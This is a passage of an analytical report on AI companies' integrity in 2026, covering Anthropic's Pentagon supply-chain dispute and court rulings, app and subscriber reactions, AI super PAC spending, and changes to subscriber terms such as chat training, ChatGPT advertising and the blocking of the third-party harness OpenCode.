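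Anthropic benefited from the publicity, but it risked far more than the $200 million contract. Hegseth had threatened the designation before Amodei refused. Anthropic later told the court that the government's measures, if enforced, would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and it could not have known that a surge in app downloads would follow. Because Anthropic took that risk, its refusal is better evidence of integrity than a statement made without any risk would be.

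The principle was also narrower than some new customers may have supposed, and anyone who switched to Claude to avoid funding military AI had misunderstood the dispute. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. In his statement, Amodei called partially autonomous weapons, such as those used in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy.

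### The government's case and the two rulings

The government's written case rested mainly on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also said the company had demanded an approval role in operational decisions and had become hostile in the press. His most specific complaint was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) says media reports in the court record identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the executive's questioning raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software.

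Anthropic replied that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use of Claude in that operation. According to Michael, the "approval role" referred to a December meeting at which Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them for an exception to one of their limits. This objection is more serious in practice than the alleged risk of sabotage, because an officer may not have time to call a supplier. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) argued more broadly that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations.

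Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws, which define a supply-chain risk differently. The courts reached opposite results.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product so as to deny its use |
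| Early ruling | Blocked the government's measures on 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation on 8 April |
| Final ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September, by 2–1 |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had wanted to make an example of a critic and had no real reason to expect sabotage. She noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, to say that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but found the wider penalties illegal.

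The D.C. Circuit's majority held that motive did not matter under the 2018 law. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through training, and the military will need new versions, so the company could restrict a future model even if it cannot alter one already in use. The majority did not accuse Anthropic of dishonesty, and Bot Mutiny quotes the court as having "no reason to doubt" that the company acts with noble intentions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

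As a result, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its systems, but Lin's order stops agencies from enforcing Trump's wider ban and blocks Hegseth's contractor boycott of Anthropic. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, considered a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

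### Public opinion before the ban

Many Americans already sympathised with Anthropic's position. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, commissioned a Morning Consult survey of 1,976 adults and presented it in *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). In the survey, 53% preferred letting AI companies restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, while 29% preferred requiring them to give the military full access. Among Republicans, 43% favoured letting companies set such limits. Respondents also saw penalising Anthropic as government overreach, by 47% to 29%.

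Morning Consult conducted the survey on 25 February, before Amodei's public refusal, Trump's ban and OpenAI's deal, so the results don't reflect reactions to those events. Most respondents (56%) had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about the dispute, so many were judging a principle that the questionnaire had just described to them. Support for limits also did not mean trust in the companies. Only 14% trusted AI companies most on decisions about AI, the same share as chose the military, while 22% chose an independent scientific or ethics board.

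### Deletions, reviews and downloads

The most widely repeated evidence of a consumer reaction comes from Sensor Tower, a market-research firm that estimates app use. The table shows day-over-day changes reported in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). A dash means Lee gave no figure.

| Measure | Fri 27 Feb | Sat 28 Feb | Sun 1 Mar | Mon 2 Mar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
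| ChatGPT uninstalls, US | – | +295% | – | – |
| ChatGPT one-star reviews | – | +775% | +100% | +480% |
| ChatGPT downloads, US | +14% | −13% | −5% | – |
| ChatGPT daily users, US | – | −13% | −5% | – |
| Claude downloads, US | +37% | +51% | – | – |
| Claude daily users, US | +12% | +5% | +8% | – |

A rise of 295% means uninstalls on Saturday were almost four times Friday's. Sensor Tower did not publish the number of uninstalls, so it is unclear whether tens of thousands of people removed the app or many more.

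Lee contrasted the 295% with an average daily change of 9% over the previous 30 days. The 9% probably overstates the underlying growth, because averaging daily percentages exaggerates growth when a series moves up and down. For example, if uninstalls alternate between 100 and 150 a day, they rise 50% one day and fall 33% the next, which averages about +8% even though they are not growing. Uninstalls cannot usually grow by 9% a day, because they would then multiply thirteenfold in a month (1.09³⁰ ≈ 13.3).

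Lee's figure for the four days from 28 February to 3 March is a better comparison. Average daily uninstalls were 200% above the previous 30 days, or three times the earlier level, so people deleted the app about as many times in those four days as they normally would in 12. Uninstalls were still rising on 3 March, so the total was probably larger by the time the reaction ended.

Lee gave only one daily count for the reviews, which was just over 5,000 one-star reviews of ChatGPT on Monday 2 March. Working backwards through the daily changes gives about 860 on Sunday, 430 on Saturday and 50 on Friday. Saturday's 775% increase was therefore only about 380 extra reviews, and most of the one-star reviews came on Monday. These numbers are weak evidence of lost customers, because leaving a review takes little effort and people can do it without giving up the app.

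Use of ChatGPT changed much less than uninstalls did. Its US daily users fell 13% on Saturday, but people who use it for work or study tend to use it less at weekends. Daily users were down only 2% from the previous week. Visits to its US website were down 17% on Sunday from the previous week, but the comparison date Lee gave was a Monday, so part of that drop may also be due to the weekend.

Claude's US downloads rose 37% and then 51%, more than doubling in two days, and on 2 March they exceeded ChatGPT's for the first time. But ChatGPT's mobile audience was still about 60 times as large, so a shift of users that was minor for OpenAI could greatly change Claude's figures. Claude's revenue from in-app subscriptions also rose, by 28% on Friday and 25% on Saturday, which is better evidence of commitment than free downloads.

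The timing helps to separate approval of Anthropic from anger at OpenAI. Claude's downloads were already rising on Friday, and OpenAI's deal came late that day, so much of the first increase probably reflects Anthropic's refusal and the publicity from Trump's attack on it. ChatGPT's downloads also rose 14% that day, then fell on Saturday, after the announcement, to about Thursday's level. Downloads of Gemini, which had no part in the negotiations, rose 9%, compared with an average of 2% over the previous month. Some people may have left ChatGPT without choosing Claude, or the news may have made people more interested in chatbots generally.

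Claude was also becoming more popular before the dispute peaked. It rose about 100 places in Apple's US store before Hegseth set his deadline, from 124th on 28 January to probably just outside the top 20 by 22 February. The dispute had been in the news since January and may have contributed to that rise, but it cannot explain all of Claude's popularity on the final weekend. Lee also noted that Anthropic had recently introduced a feature for importing memories from another chatbot, which made switching easier. Some of those who called for leaving ChatGPT cited Brockman's donation as well as the contract, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*.

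### Subscribers six months later

YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* covers a longer period. The research firm used email receipts to follow Americans who were paying for ChatGPT on 31 December 2025. It followed them until 30 June 2026, four months after the deal.

| Paying for in December | People | Still paying for ChatGPT in June |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT only | 40,857 | 80.4% |
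| ChatGPT and Claude | 2,439 | 72.5% |

Among those who had paid for both, 24.7% (about 600 people) kept only Claude, 5.0% (about 120) kept only ChatGPT, and about two-thirds kept both. Customers who dropped just one of the services were about five times as likely to keep Claude as ChatGPT.

The difference in retention is too large to be chance, but it does not show that the Pentagon deal or Claude caused anyone to leave. People who paid for both services in December had chosen Claude two months before the ban. They may already have preferred it or been trying it out before switching. They also had a substitute they knew well, so if something about ChatGPT annoyed them, such as its price or a weaker model, they would be more likely to cancel than someone who had never used Claude. YipitData describes the result as an association.

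The study also excludes people who first paid for Claude after the ban, the group that matters most for judging the boycott. Because it compares only two dates, the June figure could be the same whether cancellations jumped in March and then returned to normal or were slightly high throughout.

Even a successful boycott might not show up in these figures. Retention of 80.4% over six months means losing about 3.6% of the remaining subscribers each month. The 200,000 cancellations that QuitGPT's organisers claimed would be about 0.4% of the roughly 50 million subscribers ChatGPT had in March. An increase that small can't be distinguished from ordinary losses without the same measurement for an earlier six months. YipitData's method may also miss some direct cancellations, since it can count a subscription as active for up to 400 days unless it finds evidence that the customer cancelled. Its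 panel is somewhat more male and better off than the population.

ChatGPT was already losing market share, which makes it even harder to attribute later losses to the boycott. Its share of Americans' daily chatbot use fell from 57% in August 2025 to 42% in February 2026, according to Alberto, or about 2.5 percentage points a month. Its share would probably have fallen further in the spring without any boycott. The earlier losses also went mainly to companies other than Anthropic, which had the strictest limits on military use. In the year to January 2026, Gemini gained 10.5 percentage points of the US chatbot app market and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, gained 13.6. xAI had accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful purposes" standard before OpenAI did.

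Worldwide, ChatGPT's weekly users still rose from about 900 million at the time of the deal to more than a billion in August, so new users outnumbered those who left. Most of these users are on the free version, so the total could have risen despite a lasting loss of paying customers in the United States, where the dispute received the most attention.

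## Super PACs and lobbying on AI rules

Two networks of political groups spent most of the AI industry's money in the 2026 congressional midterms. Leading the Future, which received $25 million from Greg Brockman and his wife in 2025, favours light regulation and a single set of national rules. Public First, which Anthropic supports, favours more oversight. Critics of each network accused its backers of trying to buy the rules they would have to follow.

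### Donors and aims

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025) reprints the launch statement, which named the Brockmans, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the AI search company Perplexity among the group's supporters. OpenAI was not on the list, but Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, held talks with Andreessen Horowitz before the launch and also advised Brockman on his political spending.

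The network has one super PAC for each party and a nonprofit called Build American AI. Its main demand is a national framework that would override state laws on AI. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) summarises the industry's argument that 50 sets of rules would slow development and give China an advantage.

Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First in response. Its central body is a nonprofit, Public First Action, which works with three super PACs. Anthropic (2026) gave the nonprofit $20 million in February and listed the policies they both wanted, including more transparency from the makers of the most powerful models, export controls on AI chips, and rules aimed at AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons.

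Both networks say they want Congress to regulate AI, but they disagree about state laws. Anthropic opposes overriding them unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards, while Leading the Future would replace them with a lighter national standard.

The networks' announced totals are larger than the sums that can be traced. Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but NOTUS found only $50.3 million in the main super PAC's filing. Four people gave $12.5 million each, or $50 million of that: the Brockmans and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The remaining $75 million or so may include pledges and money given to nonprofits. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the announced total had passed $140 million by April, a rise of about $15 million. But the main super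 PAC alone received $25 million in the first quarter, which suggests that the earlier total already included promised money.

Public First Action said at the end of June that it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given $20 million of this, or at most a quarter. It gave another $20 million in July, which must have brought the total to more than $100 million and Anthropic's share to at most 40%.

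### What disclosures leave out

Super PACs must name their donors and report their spending to the Federal Election Commission, but nonprofits can keep their donors secret. As NOTUS explained, nonprofits can run advertisements about a candidate's record on AI. If the advertisements avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", the nonprofits only have to report the total they raised, once a year.

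A nonprofit can also give to a super PAC, whose filing then names the nonprofit but not its donors. In the second quarter of 2026, Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy, its super PAC for Democratic candidates, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Carson has said that Public First Action raised $30 million from nongovernmental organisations before Anthropic's first gift, but in April Anthropic was still its only disclosed donor.

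In its statement on the July gift, Anthropic (2026) said neither of its donations could be used to influence the election of any candidate. The February announcement had not mentioned this condition, although Stan reported it before the second gift. Public First Action could easily have met the condition, since it had raised about $60 million from other donors by the end of June. But if Anthropic pays for public education that those donors would have funded, their money becomes available for elections. The condition therefore limits how Anthropic's own money is spent more than it limits the effect of that money on elections.

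Leading the Future's filings show less about where its money went. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept, reports that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. In May the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained to the Federal Election Commission that such payments evaded disclosure rules. A ruling is unlikely soon, because four of the commission's six seats were vacant in October, leaving too few members to decide cases.

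In June the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, linked Build American AI to social media accounts with false identities. One posed as an AI critic and posted memes promoting violence to stop the technology. Build American AI replied that the accounts were not a "core part" of its strategy. If the link is correct, the accounts are stronger evidence against the network's integrity than the size of its donations, because fake critics, unlike open donations, work only by misleading people.

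Registered lobbying is a separate category. Companies report each quarter how much they spent on contacts with federal officials and which issues they raised, but not what they asked for. Anthropic reported $3.1 million for all of 2025 and more than $3.5 million for the first half of 2026, so its rate of spending more than doubled. That half-year total cannot include the $20 million it gave Public First Action in February, so comparing AI companies' lobbying totals would leave out most of what Anthropic spent on influencing policy and all of what Brockman gave personally.

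Anthropic also formed a conventional political action committee, AnthroPAC, in April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Unlike a super PAC, it can give money directly to candidates, and it plans to support both parties. Employees fund it voluntarily, and the law limits each of them to $5,000 a year.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

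The networks' largest contest was the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. One candidate, Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and former computer engineer, had co-written the RAISE Act, which requires major AI companies to file reports on their safeguards against catastrophic risks. Leading the Future opposed his original bill and later accepted a modified version, which became law, but the group still set out to defeat him.

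Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated that the two networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores, 42% of the $50.7 million they spent in all the primaries. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against him, which implies that Public First spent about $13.1 million supporting him. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, estimated Public First's spending at about $15 million, which does not fit Sledge's total. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, pledged a further $3.5 million to help Bores.

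Much of the argument was about the money. Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) reported in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* that Leading the Future called Bores's views extreme and portrayed him as a tool of Anthropic. Bores said AI donors had pledged $10 million to stop him because they feared his law. A rival candidate, Jack Schlossberg, told Bores he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic" that had nothing to do with standing up to Trump's donors.

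Bores finished second to Micah Lasher on 23 June. Public First outspent Leading the Future by about 60%, so spending totals alone cannot explain his loss. Timing may have helped Leading the Future, which was already campaigning against Bores in January, while Public First's Democratic super PAC had spent only about $470,000 on him by the end of March. Public First's later spending may also have made it easier to call him a company's candidate. But the attacks made Bores nationally known, and he told The Intercept that they "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

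The result alone does not show whether the advertisements caused Bores to lose or made no difference. He faced strong opponents who might have beaten him anyway, and measuring the advertisements' effect would require comparing similar voters who did and did not see them.

Leading the Future gained little on policy from the result, because Lasher had supported the RAISE Act and campaigned on AI safety. "We win either way," Carson said before the vote. The attack would make more sense as a warning to other legislators, who might decide against writing AI laws to avoid facing an $8 million campaign. Bores warned of this effect, which is hard to measure because it would consist of bills that nobody introduced. Anthropic noted in July that several states had recently passed transparency laws for AI developers, so any deterrent effect was incomplete.

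### The November elections

After the primaries, the AI super PACs mostly avoided close races. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns for limits on political money, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centres and feared for jobs. Bot Mutiny reported that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and had $34 million left. Stan reported that the super PAC ended the campaign with just over $20 million.

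Spending on safe seats may reward allies, but it makes a network's success rate almost meaningless. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) showed this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC and the model for Leading the Future. Fairshake won 91% of its races overall, including all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

The table shows some of the races that the AI networks took part in, from White's race-by-race account, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

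| Race | Network | Spending | Side it took | November result for that side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future | $4.1 million | For Darline Graham (Republican) | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future | $509,000, in the primary | For Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | Lost |
| Colorado, 8th district | Public First | $600,000 | Against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Won |
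| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First | $960,000, in the primary | For Rhett Marques (Republican) | Lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First | $263,000, in the primary | For Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Won |

Stan puts the industry's spending in South Carolina at $4.8 million. By either count, this was the most the industry spent on a competitive general-election race. Annie Andrews, the Democratic candidate, had called Graham, her opponent, "Data Center Darline".

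Party explains these results better than AI money does. The Republican lost four of the five races, whichever network was involved, and Democrats won control of Congress. Chow (2026) argued in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped Democrats win. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, which are better evidence of that anger because they listed no candidate or party. But someone may vote against a data centre because of its electricity use and have no opinion about super PACs.

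A few signs of hostility to the money are more direct. In April, advocacy organisations urged a group of Democrats to refuse Leading the Future's support. Public First Action raised $20 million in ten days around the New York primary, and its organisers attributed the donations to a backlash against the industry's spending. A few rich donors could have given most of that, so it is weak evidence of what voters think. Altman, whose company's president had helped to fund Leading the Future, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

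### Gifts by Anthropic's leaders

Amodei personally gave $1 million to Public First's bipartisan super PAC in the second quarter of 2026, without the condition that Anthropic placed on its own donations. Axios reported that the super PAC raised $3.4 million that quarter and passed $3.3 million of it to Jobs and Democracy, which was spending heavily on Bores. Most of Amodei's money therefore probably went to an election campaign. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave the same super PAC more than $2 million, so some OpenAI staff helped fund the opposition to their president's network.

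The household of Tom Brown, another Anthropic co-founder, began giving to Republicans in April 2026, when his wife, Michelle Valentine, made more than half a dozen "maximum" donations. One person may give a candidate's campaign at most $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic's Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand*, found three earlier federal donations by Brown himself, including $35 to Bernie Sanders in 2016. The others went to candidates who ran as Democrats.

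Shultz, who is openly critical of the company, called the change "conveniently timed". The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk weeks earlier, and Brown became its intermediary with the White House. The couple may also sincerely support the party, as they have told people in private. Both explanations are also possible for Brockman, who had likewise given to a Democrat before.

No boycott on the scale of QuitGPT appears to have followed Amodei's gift or those of Brown's household, probably in part because the gifts were smaller. The Brockmans gave MAGA Inc. 25 times what Amodei gave Public First, and each spouse's share was more than a thousand times a single maximum donation to a candidate. Amodei's gift also supported policies that Anthropic openly advocates, so customers who had chosen the company for its stance on safety had little reason to object.

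Who received the money probably mattered too. QuitGPT objected to the Brockmans' equal gifts to Leading the Future and MAGA Inc., but its best-known charge was that OpenAI was "funding MAGA". Brown's case is harder to explain this way, because some of the money went to Trump's party. But it received less attention, Shultz's article appeared only in October, and Anthropic's public fight with the administration made it hard to portray the company as Trump's ally. The lack of a boycott is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic's customers approve of its leaders' donations.

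### Whether political money buys favourable rules

Claypool's group describes super PACs like these as a way to punish candidates who support unwelcome regulation and reward potential allies in both parties. On this view, a network does not need to win many elections, because lawmakers who fear its money or hope for it may change their votes without any explicit bargain. The amended RAISE Act is the closest thing to an example, since Leading the Future opposed the first version and accepted the second. However, New York's legislators and governor had other reasons to amend the bill, and the industry could not stop it from passing.

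Both networks support policies that would help their donors. A national framework would spare AI companies the cost of following many state laws, and a weak one would also require less of them. Anthropic said that its proposals would bring "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". It would apply transparency rules only to the makers of the most powerful models, which weakens the common objection that large companies want regulation to burden small ones. But Anthropic also wants tighter export controls on chips and action against distillation, which would both hold back its Chinese competitors. Donors can sincerely support policies that profit them, and the profit doesn't determine whether those policies are good.

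Companies reply that rules will be written whether or not they take part. In February, Anthropic said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while vast resources went to groups that opposed AI safeguards. Larsen said he joined the New York race because of threats to make examples of candidates who wanted regulation. This is a reasonable response to the view that companies should stay out of politics altogether, and a lawmaker facing an $8 million attack may well need a defender with money. It is a less convincing defence of secret donors, since Public First could oppose Leading the Future just as well if it named all its donors.

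Leading the Future similarly says that it supports regulation but that Congress should take the lead. Its spending has so far not produced the rule it wants. Attempts to limit state AI laws failed twice in Congress in 2025 because members of both parties opposed them, and by June 2026 Congress had made little progress on Trump's proposal for a national framework.

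## New terms for subscribers: chat data, advertising and outside coding tools

Some of the angriest complaints about AI companies came from existing users whose terms had changed. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking to train its models on consumers' chats. In early 2026 OpenAI put advertisements into ChatGPT, and Anthropic stopped outside coding tools from running on its flat-rate subscriptions. Critics treated these changes as betrayals, but how fair that is depends on what each company had said beforehand.

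### Broken promises and disappointed expectations

A company breaks a promise when it commits to something and then does otherwise while the commitment still applies. Customers can feel just as let down when there was no commitment. If a café prints "free refills for life" on its loyalty cards and then charges for refills, it has broken a promise. If it has always let people sit all day over one coffee and then sets a two-hour limit, it may disappoint its regulars, but it hasn't broken a promise.

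AI companies' contracts contain few promises that the companies cannot withdraw. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which took effect on 8 October, the company may "modify, suspend, or discontinue the Services" at any time without notice. It may also revise the terms at its discretion, and anyone who keeps using Claude after a revision accepts it. Its firmest commitments to subscribers are that it will not raise the fee during a billing period and will give at least 30 days' notice of an increase. It does not have to give that notice if it keeps the fee the same but reduces what the subscription includes.

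In Mayer and colleagues' model, integrity depends on principles rather than contracts, so a lawful change can still count against a company's integrity. People may reasonably rely on a public statement even if the small print overrides it, especially if the statement was specific and clearly applied to the future. Advance notice also matters because it lets people leave or prepare before a change affects them.

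### Training on chats

Anthropic used to train on consumers' chats only in narrow circumstances. Its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2024) for American users stated that it "will not train our models on any Materials that are not publicly available", except for feedback that users submitted and chats flagged for a safety review. The *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) for British users, in force from May, contained the same promise.

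Anthropic also advertised this policy in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, its June 2024 announcement of a new model. The company called privacy a core principle and said it did not train on users' data "unless a user gives us explicit permission to do so". The software developer Simon Willison (2024) copied the passage at the time, and his copy includes a sentence that no longer appears in the announcement, in which Anthropic said it had so far never used customers' data to train its generative models.

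On 28 August 2025 Anthropic reversed its default on training with chats from Free, Pro and Max accounts, including coding sessions. The new terms allow it to use chats for "training our models, unless you opt out of training through your account settings". Business, government and education plans and the API kept their separate terms. Even when people opt out, Anthropic can train on their feedback and flagged chats. It can now use flagged chats to advance its safety research in general, as well as to detect and act on violations.

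The choice affects how long Anthropic keeps the data. The table gives the general periods from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, but Claude Fable 5 later had its own retention rule.

| Type of chat | How long Anthropic keeps it |
|---|---|
| User allows training | Up to five years in a de-identified form |
| User refuses training | Up to 30 days after the user deletes it |
| User sends feedback about it | Five years |
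| Safety systems flag it as a violation | Up to two years, and up to seven for the safety scores |

The Decoder's *Claude users must now opt out* (2025) reported that Anthropic stores conversations for just 30 days if the user opts out. According to Anthropic's help page, however, the 30 days start when a user deletes a chat. People who allow training can later opt out, and Anthropic will then leave their chats out of future training, but it will not remove the data from models it has already trained or from training runs in progress.

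Anthropic gave users more notice of this change than of its later restrictions on coding tools. It emailed them (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*) and showed them a pop-up. They originally had 31 days to decide, until 28 September, and Anthropic later extended the deadline to 8 October. After that date, they had to choose a setting before they could continue using Claude, so Anthropic did not treat silence as consent.

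The main objection was to the pop-up's design. According to a Verge article that TechYes reposted, the pop-up had a large "Accept" button, while the switch for training was in smaller print and already set to "On". A hurried user could agree to training without noticing the switch.

Anthropic said in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) that the data would help it detect scams and abuse, flag fewer harmless conversations, and improve Claude's coding and reasoning. When Loizos asked what had prompted the change, the company referred her to this post (*Anthropic users face a new choice*, 2025). Anthropic also had an obvious commercial motive, since an AI developer can learn from real coding sessions where its product fails. It was also giving up a restriction that its main competitors did not have. Wheeler, who works for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to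 online contracts, wrote that the change put Anthropic alongside other major AI providers with opt-out systems.

Anthropic probably did not break its contract. The old terms allowed it to revise them, and the new ones applied only to chats that people started or resumed after accepting them, so Anthropic did not claim a right to train on conversations finished under the old promise.

The June 2024 statement is harder to reconcile with the pop-up. Users who read the question and left the switch on gave permission, but those who clicked "Accept" without seeing it hardly gave "explicit permission". European data-protection law does not treat a pre-ticked box as consent. It allows companies to process data on other grounds, and Wheeler found that Anthropic cited one of them, its "legitimate interest". A switch that was off by default would have fully honoured the 2024 statement, though it would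 probably have produced much less data. For users who missed the switch, Anthropic broke its word on a principle it had chosen to advertise.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

Altman had spoken against advertising without ruling it out. At Harvard in May 2024, he called it a "last resort" for OpenAI's business and said he found combining advertising with AI unsettling. On OpenAI's podcast in June 2025, he said he was not totally against advertising, but that changing ChatGPT's answers in return for payment would destroy trust.

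On 16 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in the United States "in the coming weeks". *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (Willison, 2026) quotes the plan, which covered free accounts and Go, an $8-a-month subscription. The Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans would have no advertisements. Go went on sale in the United States the same day, so American customers could know about the advertisements before subscribing, but customers in India had been able to subscribe since August 2025, before the plan was announced. The test began on 9 February.

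OpenAI said advertising would let more people use its tools "with fewer usage limits or without having to pay". In March, about 94% of ChatGPT's weekly users brought in no subscription revenue. Under the company's own rules, advertisements would be separate from the answers and would not influence them, and advertisers would not see people's conversations.

Some users doubted that these rules would last. In the Hacker News discussion *Our approach to advertising*, posted by rvz, one commenter compared the rules to Google's early promise that search would carry only a few advertisements, clearly separate from the results. Another wrote that a company with no plan to avoid advertising has taken the first step towards it. Both commenters were predicting what OpenAI would do once it depended on advertising revenue, so early results from a small test could not prove them wrong.

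In a 26 March update to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI reported that the advertisements had "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that few people dismissed them. Outsiders cannot check the claim about trust without the figures or a definition of the metrics. The low dismissal rate is also ambiguous, since people may leave an advertisement on the screen either because they find it useful or because they have stopped noticing it. The test had been running for only about six weeks, which is too short to detect a slow loss of trust.

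OpenAI expanded the test in May, announcing pilots in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT Ads*, a later OpenAI post addressed partly to advertisers, described a retailer that had earned three times what it spent on ChatGPT advertisements over 28 days. The post also said OpenAI would explore letting businesses interact with consumers "in more native ways". In advertising, "native" usually means that the promotion resembles the content around it. OpenAI could do this without letting advertisers influence ChatGPT's answers, but the more an advertisement looks like an answer, the harder it is for users to tell them apart.

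In his earlier remarks, Altman called advertising undesirable but did not promise that OpenAI would never do it, and the company told users about the test before it started. His critics can fairly say that OpenAI turned to advertising early, less than two years after he called it a last resort, but that is a complaint about a change of mind, not a broken promise. OpenAI would be breaking its word if it sold influence over ChatGPT's answers.

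### Anthropic's promise to stay free of advertisements

In early February 2026, Anthropic tried to win over people who disliked OpenAI's plan by releasing a series of Super Bowl commercials with the slogan "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." They showed people asking for personal advice from a chatbot, played by an actor, that interrupted its advice to promote a product. Altman called the campaign dishonest because OpenAI had said it would not put advertisements in ChatGPT's answers.

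He had a point, because the commercials showed a practice that OpenAI had explicitly ruled out. They did not name ChatGPT, but OpenAI had announced its test less than three weeks earlier, so many viewers would have made the connection. The commercials were more defensible as a warning about where advertising might lead than as a description of OpenAI's plan.

In a blog post published with the campaign, Anthropic promised that Claude would remain free of advertisements. It said that users would not see sponsored links beside their conversations and that advertisers would not influence Claude's answers. In the autumn, Rijo reported that the company had still never sold an advertisement.

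The promise is more specific than anything Altman said, so Anthropic would have less of an excuse for abandoning it. But Anthropic left itself some room by saying it would explain why if it ever had to revisit the decision. Keeping the promise has cost Anthropic little so far, because it earns most of its money from metered use and has far fewer free users to pay for than OpenAI does. Its record on advertising will be better evidence of integrity if it ever needs the advertising revenue.

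### The block on OpenCode

A coding agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that gives the model files to read, runs the commands it chooses and returns the results. Anthropic's harness is Claude Code. Many people preferred OpenCode, an open-source alternative. Users could log in to OpenCode with a Claude subscription, and it then sent requests that imitated Claude Code's, so Anthropic's servers accepted them.

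That ended on 9 January 2026 at about 02:20 UTC, according to *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, an account by a developer who kept OpenCode as a backup. OpenCode and similar tools began returning an error stating that the login was "only authorized for use with Claude Code". Anthropic had given users no notice or time to switch. Its filters also mistakenly banned some users' accounts, which the company had to restore.

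Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, explained the block later that day. He said Anthropic had tightened its safeguards against tools that impersonated Claude Code because those tools caused bugs and usage patterns that it could not diagnose. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses* adds that users often blame the model when an outside tool fails. This is a plausible reason to want control over the harness, but it does not explain why the block had to come overnight.

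David Heinemeier Hansson, the creator of the web framework Ruby on Rails, called the move "very customer hostile". One user threatened to cancel his subscription unless Anthropic fixed the problem quickly, and another complained that he had just finished setting up his tools, according to PiunikaWeb's *Anthropic reportedly blocking non-official Claude API connections* (2026). Others sided with Anthropic. A developer known as banteg called the move the gentlest possible response to people abusing their subscriptions, since Anthropic could have closed their accounts or billed them at API prices.

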